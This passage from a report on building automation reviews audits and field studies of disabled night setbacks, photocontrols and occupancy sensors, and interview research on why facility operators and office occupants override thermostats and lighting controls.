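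The fourth site was the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which by 2012 was teaching operators to look for nights without a setback. When the auditors visited, four of its own leased buildings were running without one. After the fieldwork, management reported that nine of its ten leased buildings had begun to use setbacks and that the tenth could not. The main obstacle in the nine seems to have been that nobody had asked for setbacks.

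The auditors estimated that the department could save more than $11.5 million a year. They took annual utility costs of $300 million, assumed that 40% went on heating, ventilation and cooling and that setbacks would save 15% of this, and applied the result to 64% of the buildings:

$300 million × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.64 = $11.5 million

The last factor assumes that the department's 9,000 buildings resemble these 55, all of which were able to use a setback or had been in the past. The auditors acknowledged that some other buildings run around the clock or hold equipment that needs a constant temperature. The 64% is best read as the share of suitable buildings at four sites that were not using a setback, for whatever reason.

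### Daylight controls on the US West Coast

Lighting researchers have also measured what the controls did. A photocontrol uses a light sensor to dim or switch off electric lights when there is enough daylight. The *Sidelighting Photocontrols Field Study* (2006), by the consultancy Heschong Mahone Group, covered 123 spaces with photocontrols and daylight from windows, in 49 buildings in California, Oregon and Washington. Between October 2004 and March 2005, surveyors attached loggers to the lighting circuits and recorded the current every five minutes for two weeks. They classed a system as non-functioning if it saved no lighting energy in that time.

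By that definition, 64 of the 123 systems, or 52%, were not functioning. For each one, the surveyors also looked for the physical cause and asked the people on site about it.

| What had stopped the system | Spaces |
|---|---|
| Someone had changed the setpoint so that the system could not act | 17 |
| Someone had taped over the sensor | 7 |
| Someone had disabled the whole system | 7 |
| Someone had disconnected the sensor's wire | 4 |
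| The system had never worked | 5 |
| Maintenance staff had not yet enabled it | 4 |
| Other causes, such as blinds that were always closed | 6 |
| Unknown | 14 |

The first four rows describe deliberate acts and add up to 35 spaces, or 28% of those studied. If people had also disabled the 14 systems with an unknown cause, the share would be 40%. So the common summary that half of these controls did not work is correct, but it would be wrong to say that people disabled half of them.

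Maintenance staff had made almost all of the 17 setpoint changes at occupants' request. Occupants had taped over four of the seven covered sensors themselves. Maintenance staff therefore knew about many of these bypasses, but a utility that had counted on the savings might never have heard of them.

The way the researchers found the buildings limits how far the figures apply. *Sidelighting Photocontrols Field Study*, a conference paper by Howlett, Heschong and colleagues on the same survey, reports that professional contacts suggested 373 candidates. The team interviewed the managers of 162 by phone, visited 56 and analyzed 49. They believed only 200 to 500 such buildings existed on the West Coast, so they may have reached a sizable share. But lighting professionals may be more likely to remember buildings they are proud of, and the consultancy warned that the sample was not truly random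 and could not represent a larger population.

The 123 spaces were also not independent, because spaces in the same building tended to have the same outcome. In 33 buildings, the surveyors studied more than one space and tried to include both working and non-working systems. They still found 12 buildings where nothing worked, 10 where everything did and only 11 with a mixture. If the spaces had been independent, about 23 buildings would have been mixed. One installer or maintenance department probably determined the outcome for a whole building. The 95% margin of error on the 52% is about 9 percentage points if the spaces are treated as independent, and about 14 if each building counts as a single case. Neither margin accounts for how the team found the buildings.

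The result also depended on the type of room. Photocontrols were not working in 9 of 34 classrooms but in 12 of 15 library spaces, four of which were in the same library. The researchers had aimed for about a third schools, a third offices and a third other buildings. A survey with more schools would probably have reported a lower rate.

An earlier study by the same firm, covering 33 spaces with skylights, shows how much building design can matter. Almost all the photocontrols worked, and the average system achieved 98% of its predicted savings. Occupants who overrode the controls turned the lights off, whereas people in rooms with windows turned them on. Overriding a lighting control can therefore save energy, so a count of disabled controls doesn't measure how much energy is wasted.

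### Lighting controls in Oregon, five years on

The most reassuring count comes from EMI Consulting's *C&I Lighting Controls Savings and Persistence Study* (2015). Engineers visited 162 commercial and industrial sites that had received subsidies from Energy Trust of Oregon for efficient lighting, controls or both, and found that 99% of the 4,259 controls they inspected were operational. Controls from 2010 were operational almost as often (98.4%) as those from 2013 and 2014 (98.8%).

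The engineers also logged the lights for at least three weeks. Relative to each site's stated operating hours, lights with controls ran for 38% less time than lights without them. The controls as a group were therefore reducing light use, so measurements support the good result as well as visual inspection.

It provides little evidence about daylight controls, however. About nine in ten of the devices were occupancy sensors, and only about two dozen responded to daylight. Many were in warehouses and industrial spaces. People may be more likely to leave occupancy sensors alone, because these normally act when a room is empty, while a photocontrol changes the light while people are working.

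The figure may also look better than it should because of which projects took part. The engineers chose projects at random within groups defined by age, size and type, which is a better method than asking professional contacts. But 204 of the projects they approached refused or did not respond, more than the 162 that took part. A manager who had removed subsidized sensors may have been less willing to let an inspector in.

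Of the 3,752 subsidized controls, 55 were not operational. More than half of the 55 had apparently never been installed, and others were missing or broken. Some staff said sensors had been removed during renovations, or because the sensors turned off the lights while people were in the room. Many could not explain why a sensor was missing because it had been removed before they took the job.

### Why no general rate follows

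| Count | What was counted | How people judged it | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of Toronto | 57 sites | Survey by city staff | Some automation features disabled | 40% |
| U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General | 55 buildings | Largely managers' accounts | Night setback not in use | 64% |
| Heschong Mahone Group | 123 spaces | Two weeks of logging | No lighting energy saved | 52% |
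| Heschong Mahone Group | 123 spaces | Inspection and interviews | Deliberately disabled | 28% to 40% |
| EMI Consulting | 4,259 controls | Inspection and interviews | Missing, broken or otherwise not operational | 1% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things. Part of the gap between Toronto and Oregon comes from the unit counted. The Toronto figure includes a whole site if any feature was disabled, while the Oregon engineers counted each sensor separately. They found 55 failed controls among 106 sites with subsidized controls. EMI Consulting did not publish a count by site, so the share of sites with at least one failed control could be anywhere from about 1%, if all 55 were in one warehouse, to about half, if each was at a different site.

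Daylight controls in 20 office and public spaces in Minnesota and Wisconsin achieved 51% of the savings that ideal control would have produced, according to Building Design+Construction's *Most daylight harvesting schemes fall short of performance goals, says study*. tED magazine's *Study finds commissioning of daylight harvesting control systems critical to success* explains that the researchers measured the controls first as they found them and then after retuning them. A badly tuned control can lose half its potential savings without anyone having disabled it. The comparable West Coast figure is 25%, the average share of predicted savings that all 123 systems achieved, rather than 52%, which is the share of systems that saved nothing.

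Reports from people on site are informative but not fully reliable. The Heschong Mahone surveyors asked their hosts, typically facility managers, to rate how well the photocontrols were working, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (well). Systems that worked averaged 5.8, while systems that saved nothing averaged 3.7, close to the middle of the scale. The Department of Energy's auditors relied on such accounts, so they may have missed setbacks that managers wrongly believed were running. Managers may also prefer not to tell an auditor that they switched something off.

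The same trained surveyors judged each photocontrol on the spot, before they had the loggers' data. They were right about 109 of the 123, but they mistook 10 of the 64 non-functioning systems for working ones. In another five spaces, they found no trace of the photocontrols that reliable sources had told them existed, and they left those spaces out of the analysis. If someone had removed the controls, the count excludes the most complete form of disabling.

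Software could check far more equipment than a team of surveyors, but it can't recognize every bypass. If analysts count only the ones it recognizes, a building where people use tape and switches will appear to have fewer bypasses than one where people enter commands on the screen.

A visit also records only what is disabled at that moment, so a high count may reflect a few long-forgotten overrides. All the counts in the table are more than ten years old, so they don't establish how people treat newer controls.

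An owner can still find the rate for a particular group of buildings by combining methods from these studies. The owner could choose sites at random, as the Oregon engineers did, then log what the equipment does and ask about each system that doesn't respond, as the West Coast surveyors did. The owner would also have to decide beforehand whether to count devices, rooms or buildings, and to record equipment that never worked separately from equipment that somebody turned off. Staff will answer more honestly about why people turned equipment off if they know the owner wants to fix the controls rather than blame someone.

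## Why facility staff override the automation

Operators rarely write down why they override a control, so most of what researchers know comes from asking them. The broadest study, *Behavioral strategies to bridge the gap between potential and actual savings* (Moezzi, Hammer and colleagues, 2014), examined why building staff pass up low-cost energy savings. It was done for the California Air Resources Board, the state agency responsible for air pollution and greenhouse gases.

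The team began with a four-hour workshop in San Francisco, where 21 operators, managers and researchers told stories from their work. They asked for stories because politics can stop people from writing such things down or saying them in formal settings. The team then interviewed ten operators, three energy managers, nine other building staff and eight outside experts. They also studied four buildings closely and analyzed a survey of 9,261 occupants in 101 California buildings. Most of the operators worked in buildings with good energy ratings, so they probably had more money and support than usual.

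Several later interview studies agree with this one, but they are not independent of each other. Ruiz and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues, and Hahn, Heiler and colleagues in *The Information Gap in Occupant-Centric Building Operations* (2022) all drew on one international research program and asked similar sets of 22 or 23 questions. Abuimara, Hobson and colleagues drew on the same program and asked a similar set of questions in *Current state and future challenges in building management* (2021), for which they interviewed 30 professionals in North America. Ruiz and colleagues interviewed people in Canada, Germany and other countries, probably including some of the people in the smaller studies. None of these studies was mainly about overrides, so the reasons for overriding have to be inferred from what operators said about complaints, energy and their equipment.

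### Complaints reach the operator, and the energy bill goes elsewhere

Moezzi and colleagues asked staff at the four buildings they studied what makes a good building. The crew of a large office tower said that a good building "has no complaints". They also worried that the tower could get a reputation as a bad building, which they thought would be very hard to lose. Interviewees across the study said that customer service takes priority over energy saving whenever the two conflict, except during an emergency request to cut power. One operator made whatever changes occupants asked for and said, "I don't balance that request with energy use. Maybe this is wrong."

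Some operators act before anyone complains. In two of the four buildings, operators had narrowed the range within which the temperature could drift before heating or cooling started, for example from 70–75°F to 71.5–74.5°F, because they expected too many complaints otherwise. According to studies that Moezzi and colleagues cite, such changes increase heating and cooling energy use by roughly 10% per degree.

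Other operators turn the automation off when occupants complain. Parsons (2012) reports in *Comment*, a column in a Canadian engineering magazine, that a specialist who tests building systems often found operators running the equipment by hand, desperate to fend off angry occupants. One of the ten German operators Hahn and colleagues interviewed had tried controlling the lights with occupancy sensors, which can switch the lights off while someone is sitting still at a desk. The staff deactivated the sensors after too many complaints.

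Most of the California operators did not regularly see an energy bill, which another department often paid. Even those most attentive to energy said they spent no more than 10% of their time actively thinking about it. In one of the four buildings, where tenants paid for their own energy, the operator kept handwritten logs of energy use but had little reason or power to do more.

The pressure can also come from the building's owner. One owner wanted everything ready for early Monday morning, so the operator ran the heating and cooling at full capacity on Sunday, even with nobody inside. An auditor who found that equipment running might blame the operator, who was following the owner's wishes.

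Some of the operators in the international interviews had employers who enforced strict energy rules and disregarded comfort entirely. Ruiz and colleagues found that operators who saw their job as only saving energy had much more strained relations with occupants. How operators act therefore depends partly on which failures their employers notice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Leaving an air handler on automatic control carries a 10% chance each day of a complaint, which costs $50 of staff time. Overriding the automation prevents the complaint but wastes $40 of energy a day.

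Leaving the automation on costs the organization an average of $5 a day in staff time (a 10% chance of a complaint that costs $50 to handle), while overriding it costs $40 a day in wasted energy. Over 250 working days, that is $1,250 for handling 25 complaints, against $10,000 of energy, so the organization should leave the automation on. But even a careful, skilled operator who knows the equipment well will override it if judged only on complaints, because the wasted energy doesn't count against them.

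The choice changes with what the employer counts:

| What counts for the operator | Daily cost of leaving it on | Daily cost of overriding | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | $5.00 | $0 | Override |
| Complaints and the full energy cost | $5.00 | $40.00 | Leave it on |
| Complaints and a tenth of the energy cost | $5.00 | $4.00 | Override |
| The same, with a colleague taking half the complaint work | $2.50 | $4.00 | Leave it on |

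The operator does not need to care about energy as much as the organization does. If the operator gives energy an eighth of its full weight, the two options are equal, and any more weight favors the automation. Help with complaints is not enough if the operator gives energy no weight, because $2.50 is still more than zero. Some help with complaints and a little weight on energy can work together even when neither would be enough alone.

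Showing operators the energy cost changes their choice only if they, or someone they answer to, care about it. Some operators care without any reward. One told Moezzi and colleagues about making large savings in a previous job, even though the tenant took no interest in the savings. Others may need a response from a manager. According to a story from the workshop, an official at the New York City Housing Authority gave each crew a monthly fuel target. Crews that went over it had to come in and talk, and crews that stayed under it received an award seal. Some got down to 78% of their fuel budget, and when the official stopped giving out seals, crews called to ask for them. The story has no comparison group, and the official combined information, recognition and an awkward conversation, so it is not possible to tell which of them worked.

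The example also assumes that a complaint costs the operator only $50 of time. If a complaint could damage the operator's standing, it might feel like a $500 loss. The expected cost of leaving the automation on would then be $50 a day, and the operator would override even if charged for all the wasted energy. In that case, a manager's support would help more than an energy display, because an operator can stand firm against complaints only if the boss agrees. One experienced facilities manager said a change affecting 3,000 people might bring five complaints, and that staff have to stand their ground.

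The organization's own calculation could also be wrong if it counts only the operator's time. At a 10% chance of a complaint, the complaint would have to cost $400 for the override to break even, and the operator's time accounts for only $50 of that. One engineer in the California study worked in a building whose tenants billed their staff's time at $500 an hour. At that rate, a person distracted by the heat would lose the other $350 in 42 minutes. If a complaint reflects that much lost work, the override is worth the energy it uses.

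### Staff lack time to repair the cause

An override can stop a complaint within minutes, while finding the underlying fault may take days. Many operators in the California study described their work as putting out fires. One was on a crew of three that looked after several dozen buildings, and others said that once-large crews had shrunk to a few people. Balaji and colleagues' interviewees also reported staff shortages.

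Under these conditions, staff can put off even a cheap improvement for a long time. *Operational Effectiveness in Use of BAS* (Bobker, Joseph and colleagues, 2013) describes students at City College of New York who investigated the pumps that send water around the campus. They found that the pumps slowed only to a certain point when demand was low, and they estimated what excess pumping might cost. The chief engineer, who had been at the plant for more than twenty years, did not adopt their measure of pump efficiency. Unlike other problems at the plant, any excess pumping was not threatening operations.

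Markus, Hobson and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Does a knowledge gap contribute to the performance gap?* They showed 11 operations professionals an analysis of data from the professionals' own buildings, and only two were interested in changing the controls in response. The researchers suggest that the others may not have understood the analysis well enough or may have been avoiding risk. Lack of time would also explain it, as would a reasonable judgment that some of the changes weren't worth making.

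Overrides also affect how much a repair is worth. Suppose a $700 repair would end the complaints in the invented example. If the automation is on, the repair saves $5 a day and takes 140 days to pay for itself. If the operator has been overriding the automation, the repair lets the operator release the override, which saves $40 a day and pays for the repair in 17.5 days. A manager who doesn't know about the override will expect the repair to take 140 days to pay for itself and may reject it.

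Operators cannot fix some of the causes. Most operators of old buildings told Afroz and colleagues that the walls, windows and roofs had deteriorated and no longer insulated well. One German operator explained that knowing every occupant's preferred temperature would not help, because the central system could adjust only the temperature of the water it supplied to the whole building. Running the heating longer or hotter may be these operators' only remedy until someone pays for construction work.

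### The control logic is hard to read

Bobker and colleagues, who had taught building operators for several years, observed that operators want to know the basis for a control sequence and are likely to override it if they don't know it. Their observation comes from classroom and field experience rather than a survey, but it is plausible.

Many systems save energy by raising the supply air temperature on mild days, when the rooms need little cooling. An operator who is used to seeing 55°F may find 62°F on the screen one morning with no explanation. The higher reading looks like a sign of a failed valve or sensor. If a room is also warm, the obvious response is to lock the setpoint at 55°F. The room then cools down, which seems to confirm the fault, but the system can no longer raise the temperature to save energy.

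Newer screens do not necessarily prevent this. Clark and Renz, engineers at a US Army Corps of Engineers laboratory, compared three generations of displays for an air handler in *A Situation Awareness Framework for Designing Effective Interfaces for Smart Buildings* (2026). The amount of data on the screen grew by roughly two to three times with each generation, while the main parts of the machine hardly changed. Clark and Renz argue that a display should clearly show the current operating mode, any overrides and why a setpoint has moved. Their paper proposes a way to design screens and does not study why operators override.

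A researcher at the California workshop said that operators who can't follow a system reduce it to what they understand, often by putting parts of it under manual control. The automation then can't coordinate the equipment properly, which causes further problems, and people usually don't restore all the settings correctly. In older buildings, a visitor could see how the staff were running the place by looking at a room of hand-off-auto switches. Those settings are now in software, where a colleague may not notice them.

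Moezzi and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to the systems' design and doubt that more training would solve it. The problem may grow as controllers become more complex. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a research review, concludes that operators need to understand, override and check automated decisions, and that opaque numerical controllers do not let them.

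### Training leaves with the people trained

Turnover like that in Toronto's arenas does more damage when the original training was limited. One California operator got about 15 minutes of instruction on a new automation system. The office tower's crew had a short session before the building was fully occupied, when they could not yet have known which rooms would cause trouble. According to the trade publication ACHR News, staff taking over a building often get a brief, rushed explanation of its alarms that is lost among everything else they must learn.

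Operators may gain their most important knowledge later, as they learn how their particular building behaves. If they don't write it down, it is lost when they leave. In one local government building, a lead staff member was responsible for energy conservation, including enforcing a ban on space heaters. After that person left, several departments took up parts of the work with little coordination.

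Poor training does not always lead to overrides. The operator with 15 minutes of instruction, who worked in that same government building, hesitated to change the designers' settings and mostly left them alone. The tower's crew also had little training but was more willing to override. The tower had a large contracted team that strongly emphasized customer service, while the government operator told occupants frankly that the building could not suit everyone. An operator who does not understand the system may override it or leave a bad setting alone, depending on what happens when somebody complains.

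Training can still help. Bobker and colleagues found operators eager to learn and enthusiastic about better practices once they understood the full reasoning behind them. Explaining why the supply air gets warmer on mild days might prevent the override in the example above, but each new operator will need the same explanation.

### Outside contractors control the programming

The government operator could watch the system and do basic tasks, but needed a contractor for changes as simple as a new schedule. The operator suspected that the contractor was protecting a source of work, "understandably so". However, a contractor might reply that an untrained person can do a lot of damage by changing a program.

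Operators who could change the programming were better off. The chief engineer of a large state office could program the automation and was one of the few people in the study who seemed fully satisfied with it. Another operator got university students to do extra programming through an open communication standard.

These cases suggest that operators sometimes override the automation because they can't change its settings themselves, which has little to do with disliking it. If correcting a wrong schedule requires a purchase order and a contractor's visit next week, an override may be the only correction the operator can make today. The study did not measure how often this happens, but an owner could check by comparing standing overrides with the list of changes that only the contractor can make.

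### When the operator knows better

In the example so far, the organization has been right and the operator has been responding to poor incentives. But operators also override the automation because it, or the policy behind it, is wrong for their building.

A building scientist told Moezzi and colleagues about a large office building whose interior needed cooling on about 360 days a year. When its operators followed a California governor's order on temperature setpoints, energy use rose because they were cooling the interior more than before. This could happen if, for example, an order lowers winter temperatures to save heating and staff apply it to rooms that need cooling all year. An operator who had quietly ignored the order would have saved energy but looked disobedient in an audit.

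Operators also have information the sensors do not provide. The German operators named conversations with occupants as a useful source about twice as often as data from the automation system. Occupants' reports of strange noises and unusual temperatures led staff to faults the system had missed. *Automation Didn't Eliminate the Operator* (2026), an opinion essay in the trade press, points out that the same alarm can mean different things depending on the weather, the history of the equipment and who is using the room.

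Sometimes an operator's work makes an automated building usable. Another building scientist said an operator who worked almost around the clock had rescued an advanced building that would otherwise have been a disaster, which an outside consultant probably could not have done. In the office tower, the system couldn't heat or cool a small group working on a Saturday without serving almost half the floors. Running it for them wastes energy because of the system's design, but leaving them without ventilation would be no better.

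But operators can be wrong about comfort because they hear mainly from people who complain. In the survey of 101 buildings, only 47% of occupants were satisfied with the temperature. Among the dissatisfied, 54% said they were often too cold in summer and 55% often too hot, and people could choose both. Moezzi and colleagues cite measurements from 37 other California buildings, where summer temperatures were below the comfort range 32% of the time and above it only 9% of the time. An operator who turns up the cooling after each complaint about heat may be making a larger number of people cold, including some who never complain.

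In a few buildings, equipment stopped or ran for shorter hours by accident, and nobody complained. Staff realized they had been running it more than people needed. An operator could test an override deliberately by releasing it for a week in mild weather, watching the temperatures, and asking people in the affected rooms whether they are comfortable, including those who have never complained. If the rooms become uncomfortable, the operator has evidence for a repair or a permanent change to the program.

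### Why staff may keep an override quiet

None of these studies asked operators directly why they do not report overrides. The studies document related behavior, and applying their findings to unreported overrides is an inference.

An experienced facilities manager in the California study preferred changes that nobody could see. Visible changes bring reactions and often complaints, the manager said, while invisible ones can be adjusted before occupants notice. The manager was talking about hiding energy-saving measures from occupants. An operator might hide an override from a boss in the same way, but the interview does not show that. Some operators also admitted bending the truth when it was convenient, for example by telling occupants that green building rules prevented a change they had asked for.

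Moezzi and colleagues also documented conditions that make reporting difficult. Operators often had low status and no good way to reach senior management. One interviewee said operators often get the feeling from their bosses that "they aren't worth much". Some worked behind unmarked doors, out of sight of the people they served. Several departments influenced energy use, but none was responsible for it, so operators may not have known whom to tell about an override that wasted energy.

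These conditions suggest several reasons why operators might not report overrides. An operator who reports one may be told to remove it and then have to deal with the complaints again. In the invented example, reporting could cost the operator $5 a day and bring no benefit. A report might also look like an admission that the operator couldn't fix the underlying fault. An operator may also stay silent without meaning to hide anything, because a command meant to last an hour may not seem worth mentioning and there may be no place to record it.

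Operators may leave overrides unreported for different reasons, which call for different responses. Those who fear blame need to know that a report will lead to help, and those with nobody to tell need a named person who will answer. For those who lack time, a short comment field beside the override may be enough. An owner who assumes that operators are hiding every override they don't report could respond with stricter monitoring, which would give operators a reason to hide overrides they had just not thought to mention.

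Operators do sometimes object openly. A university told its staff to let temperatures drift across a 10°F range before heating or cooling started. Operators protested so widely that the university abandoned the plan. The operators had a specific proposal to oppose and many colleagues who agreed with them. An operator dealing alone with a bad sensor has neither, and can solve the immediate problem without asking anyone.

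Occupants of the office tower could submit ordinary work orders or send anonymous suggestions to management. The anonymous channel was popular, and people used it to report odors and broken equipment because they felt more comfortable leaving their names off. Operators might also be more willing to report that a control doesn't work if they could do so anonymously. Anonymity would suit a general warning better than a record of a particular override, since the next operator may need to ask the person who made the override whether the reason still holds.

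## Why occupants override thermostats and lighting controls

Operators usually hear about an uncomfortable room from someone else, while its occupants can act at once by changing the thermostat or, if there isn't one, blocking a vent. The best evidence on how quickly people act comes from homes, where connected thermostats record every setpoint change.

### How long people wait before changing a thermostat

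Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used records from about 27,000 thermostats whose owners had agreed to share their data. For each manual change, they noted its size and the time since the last setpoint change. They treated the size as a measure of how uncomfortable the person was, and the time as how long the discomfort took to build up.

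Larger overrides came sooner. Among people living alone, half of the 2°F overrides came within 28 minutes and half of the 8°F overrides within 15. The figures for all homes were only slightly longer. For people who wanted more cooling, Kane and Sharma fitted the curve

*T* = 0.54 · e^(−0.083 · *D*)

where *T* is the median wait in hours and *D* is the size of the override in °F. Each extra degree shortens the wait by about 8%.

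Kane and Sharma counted only overrides made within two hours of the previous change, so their data don't show that half of all people will override a 2°F change within half an hour. People who put up with the new temperature, or waited three hours, were left out. Kane and Sharma also had to estimate when people were at home from motion sensors, which according to an earlier study detect a person who is present only about a third of the time. They therefore treated gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as time at home. When they allowed longer gaps, the estimated waits before an override also became longer.

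The model is also based on an assumed motive that nobody measured. More than half of the overrides reversed a setting the same person had made earlier, so they were not objections to the automation. About four in ten reduced energy use, and some of the people who made them may have wanted to save money or been about to go to bed.

Discomfort alone also doesn't easily explain how quickly people make the largest overrides. A house rarely cools by 8°F in 15 minutes, so someone who raises the setpoint by 8°F that soon has probably not felt the temperature drop that far. They may have heard the heating stop or seen the new setpoint on the display. They may also believe that a higher setting warms the room faster, as roughly 30% of people do, according to earlier research that Kane and Sharma cite. This belief is wrong for most home systems, because the thermostat only switches the heating on and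 off.

A later dissertation from the same university, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, tested the idea that discomfort accumulates, so that a person might tolerate a slightly cold room for an hour but a very cold one for only ten minutes. Using data from 634 thermostats, it compared models based on this idea with a fixed temperature limit and a fixed delay. The models based on accumulated discomfort predicted overrides better on one statistical measure and about equally well on another. The dissertation also found that some overrides were part of people's routines.

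Electricity companies have a practical interest in these waits. Some pay customers to let the company adjust their thermostats for a few hours when demand is high, and customers can override the adjustment. In a Massachusetts pilot that Kane and Sharma cite, 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event, and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one. If the same fraction of the remaining participants had given up every hour, 10% over three hours would have become about 25% over eight. Most of the difference could come from the extra hours, so the pilot is only weak evidence that people become less patient as an event goes on.

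Override rates also vary a great deal between studies, so the rate in one program is a poor predictor of the rate in another. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) found a rate of 12.9% across 6,389 thermostats in the summer of 2019, while *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that users overrode 35% of the adjustments. In the 2021 study, the rate depended on outdoor temperature, event length, how often people normally changed their setpoint, and their earlier experience of such events.

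### Reasons other than temperature

In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) sent short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado. Some surveys arrived just after a thermostat change and others at random times. Each asked what the person had done in the past hour, such as opening a window or changing clothes, and why.

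Of the 220 answers that gave a reason, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold, and 47% gave a different or additional reason. One person wanted to hear a Zoom call, and another wrote "Wife". Nineteen answers cited what somebody else wanted, and only one mentioned cost.

The 47% includes answers about windows, blinds, fans and clothing as well as thermostats, so it isn't the share of thermostat overrides with other motives. People who had changed the thermostat more often gave temperature as the reason. The households were also volunteers, surveyed in mild autumn weather. Even so, software that treated every such action as a request for a different temperature would often be wrong.

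### How an occupancy sensor fails in both directions

Occupancy sensors turn lights on when a room is occupied and off after a set delay once it empties, according to WBDG, an online guide to building design. A sensor can miss someone who is sitting still or around a corner and turn the lights off. It can also respond to something that isn't a person and keep the lights on in an empty room. *Behavioral Aspects of Lighting and Occupancy Sensors in Private Offices* (Pigg, Eilers and Reed, 1996) describes one sensor that responded to a small flag moving in air currents and another that responded to a fan left running overnight.

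A longer delay makes the lights less likely to go out while someone is in the room, but keeps them on longer after people leave. The delays in that study averaged about ten minutes, and the most frequent complaint was still that the lights went out while someone was in the room.

Turning the lights off on someone costs far more than leaving them on in an empty office. The offices used about 160 watts for lighting. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, ten minutes of light in an empty office costs 0.4 cents. If the lights going out costs someone paid $30 an hour one minute of work, that is 50 cents, or 125 times as much. The person in the dark also notices immediately and has a reason to stop it from happening again, while nobody is in the empty office to notice the waste.

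Julia Day and William O'Brien, who study how people use buildings, collected examples of how occupants work around automated controls. Gomez's *High-efficiency building bloopers revealed through occupant studies* describes one from an office where the lights kept going out because the sensor was around a corner. The occupant put a toy drinking bird, which rocks back and forth by itself, in front of the sensor. This stopped the interruptions to work, but the lights then stayed on even when the office was empty, wasting electricity.

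Occupants also bypass lighting controls when unwanted light bothers them. Smithsonian magazine's *The Things People Do To Foil Energy-Saving Buildings* describes a remote weather station with motion sensors and no light switches. The scientists needed darkness to see out of the windows at night, so they had to sit still for 15 to 20 minutes until the lights went out. If anyone sneezed, the lights came back on and they had to start again. In another building, someone covered a sensor because the lights were causing headaches.

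Some sensors can be set so that a person turns the lights on and the sensor only turns them off. With that setting and a wall switch, the weather station's staff could have worked in the dark, and the sensor would still have turned off any lights they forgot. But stories like these don't show how common such bypasses are. In the Oregon survey of lighting controls, nearly all the devices were still working, and most of them were occupancy sensors.

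### Leaving the switching to the sensor

Occupants who don't bypass a sensor can still reduce its savings by relying on it. Pigg and his coauthors tested this in a new business school building at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. For eleven months in 1995, they monitored 63 offices, nearly all private, and recorded every minute whether the lights were on and whether the sensor detected anyone.

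In 18 offices, the sensors controlled the lights as usual. In another 21, the researchers disconnected the sensors from the lights but kept recording their readings to see what people did without automatic switching. The remaining offices had daylight controls.

People with working sensors were about half as likely to turn off the lights when they left as people without automatic switching. The difference was clearest for absences of four hours or more. Without automatic switching, the occupants of 20 of the 21 offices turned off the lights by hand at least 90% of the time, and they left them on overnight only three times during the whole study. With working sensors, the occupants of seven of the 18 offices still turned them off more than 90% of the time, while those of four did so less than 5% of the time.

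This reduced the savings because the lights stayed on after each departure until the sensor's delay ended. Using data from the offices with disconnected sensors, the researchers calculated that automatic switching would save 234 hours of lighting a year if people behaved as before. The actual saving was 164 hours, or 30% less. People with sensors also used the full overhead lighting more often (95% of the time the lights were on, against 89%), though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

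The researchers had disconnected some of the sensors, including one woman's. She didn't know this and asked why her lights never turned off by themselves. Once she found out, she began turning them off by hand. Her case suggests that merely believing the sensor worked had kept her from turning off the lights herself.

The group without automatic switching had more staff and fewer faculty, and its members spent more time in their offices. The researchers adjusted for these differences where they could. The result may not apply to rooms that nobody thinks of as their own, such as bathrooms, where people may be less likely to turn off the lights. In these private offices, the sensors cost $50 or more each and saved about a dollar of electricity a year.

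The absence of overrides doesn't show that a control is working well. In the experiment, the four offices where people almost never used the switch would look like a success in a record of overrides, even though their occupants had stopped doing something that saved more energy than the sensor did.

### What occupants say about control

Office workers often say they want more control than they have. Ouf, Tamas and O'Brien (2019), in *Usability and comfort in Canadian offices*, interviewed 170 employees at their offices in 23 buildings on one university campus. Of these, 88% said their lighting, heating, cooling and ventilation were somewhat or too automated. The same share wanted more manual control, and nobody wanted more automation.

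Temperature was the biggest problem. On a five-point scale, people rated their thermal comfort at 2.8 on average and their ability to adjust it at 1.7. Many said changing the thermostat had no effect.

People who felt more in control also tended to be more comfortable, though the correlation was moderate (0.38). Feeling in control may make people more comfortable, but people who are already comfortable may also assume the thermostat works because they rarely have to test it.

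Some of the workarounds in these offices had little to do with a lack of controls, and a better thermostat would not have solved the problems behind them. Two people had covered their air vents with cheesecloth to catch dust. Others had removed bulbs from lights that they could switch on and off but not dim. One had covered a fluorescent light with paper, which created a fire hazard.

van Someren, Beaman and Shao (2018), in *Users' experiences of lighting controls*, interviewed nine academics at the University of Reading in England. All but one preferred their own lamps to the ceiling lights in their offices. One kept the blinds turned edge-on to draw attention away from ugly window frames, and described this as a feeling of control and of overriding the decisions of "some faceless building services engineer". For this person, the satisfaction seems to have come partly from having the last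 word.

Several of the academics couldn't work out some of their controls. One had discovered only by accident that holding down a classroom switch dimmed the lights. Most of the group worked in building research, so a lack of technical knowledge probably wasn't the reason. They found a similar switch in the chemistry building easy to use because it had clear labels.

The same academics mostly approved of automatic lighting in corridors. People may mind automation less in places they only walk through, where a mistake doesn't interrupt their work. If so, the answers from the Canadian offices may reflect how people feel about automation in their own workspaces, not automation in general.

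### Genie: more control over office temperatures

In the longest of these studies, researchers gave office workers more control and recorded how they used it. Genie, a web-based thermostat, was in use for 21 months in a five-story computer science building at the University of California, San Diego, and had 220 registered users (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016). Three of the researchers had also conducted the interviews about forgotten overrides described earlier.

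The building's wall thermostats had a slider without numbers, designed to change the temperature by 1°F in either direction. An after-hours button ran the system for two hours, but only 36% of the people surveyed or interviewed knew about it. Genie showed the actual temperature and setpoint, and let users change the setpoint by 3°F in either direction, run the system for up to 14 hours, and send comments to the building manager. The wall thermostats kept working alongside Genie.

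In a survey at the end of the study, people rated their comfort at 4.2 out of 5 with Genie and 2.9 with the wall thermostats. Only 32 people responded. They had chosen to use Genie, and those who liked it may have been more willing to respond. People without a thermostat in their own office found Genie especially useful.

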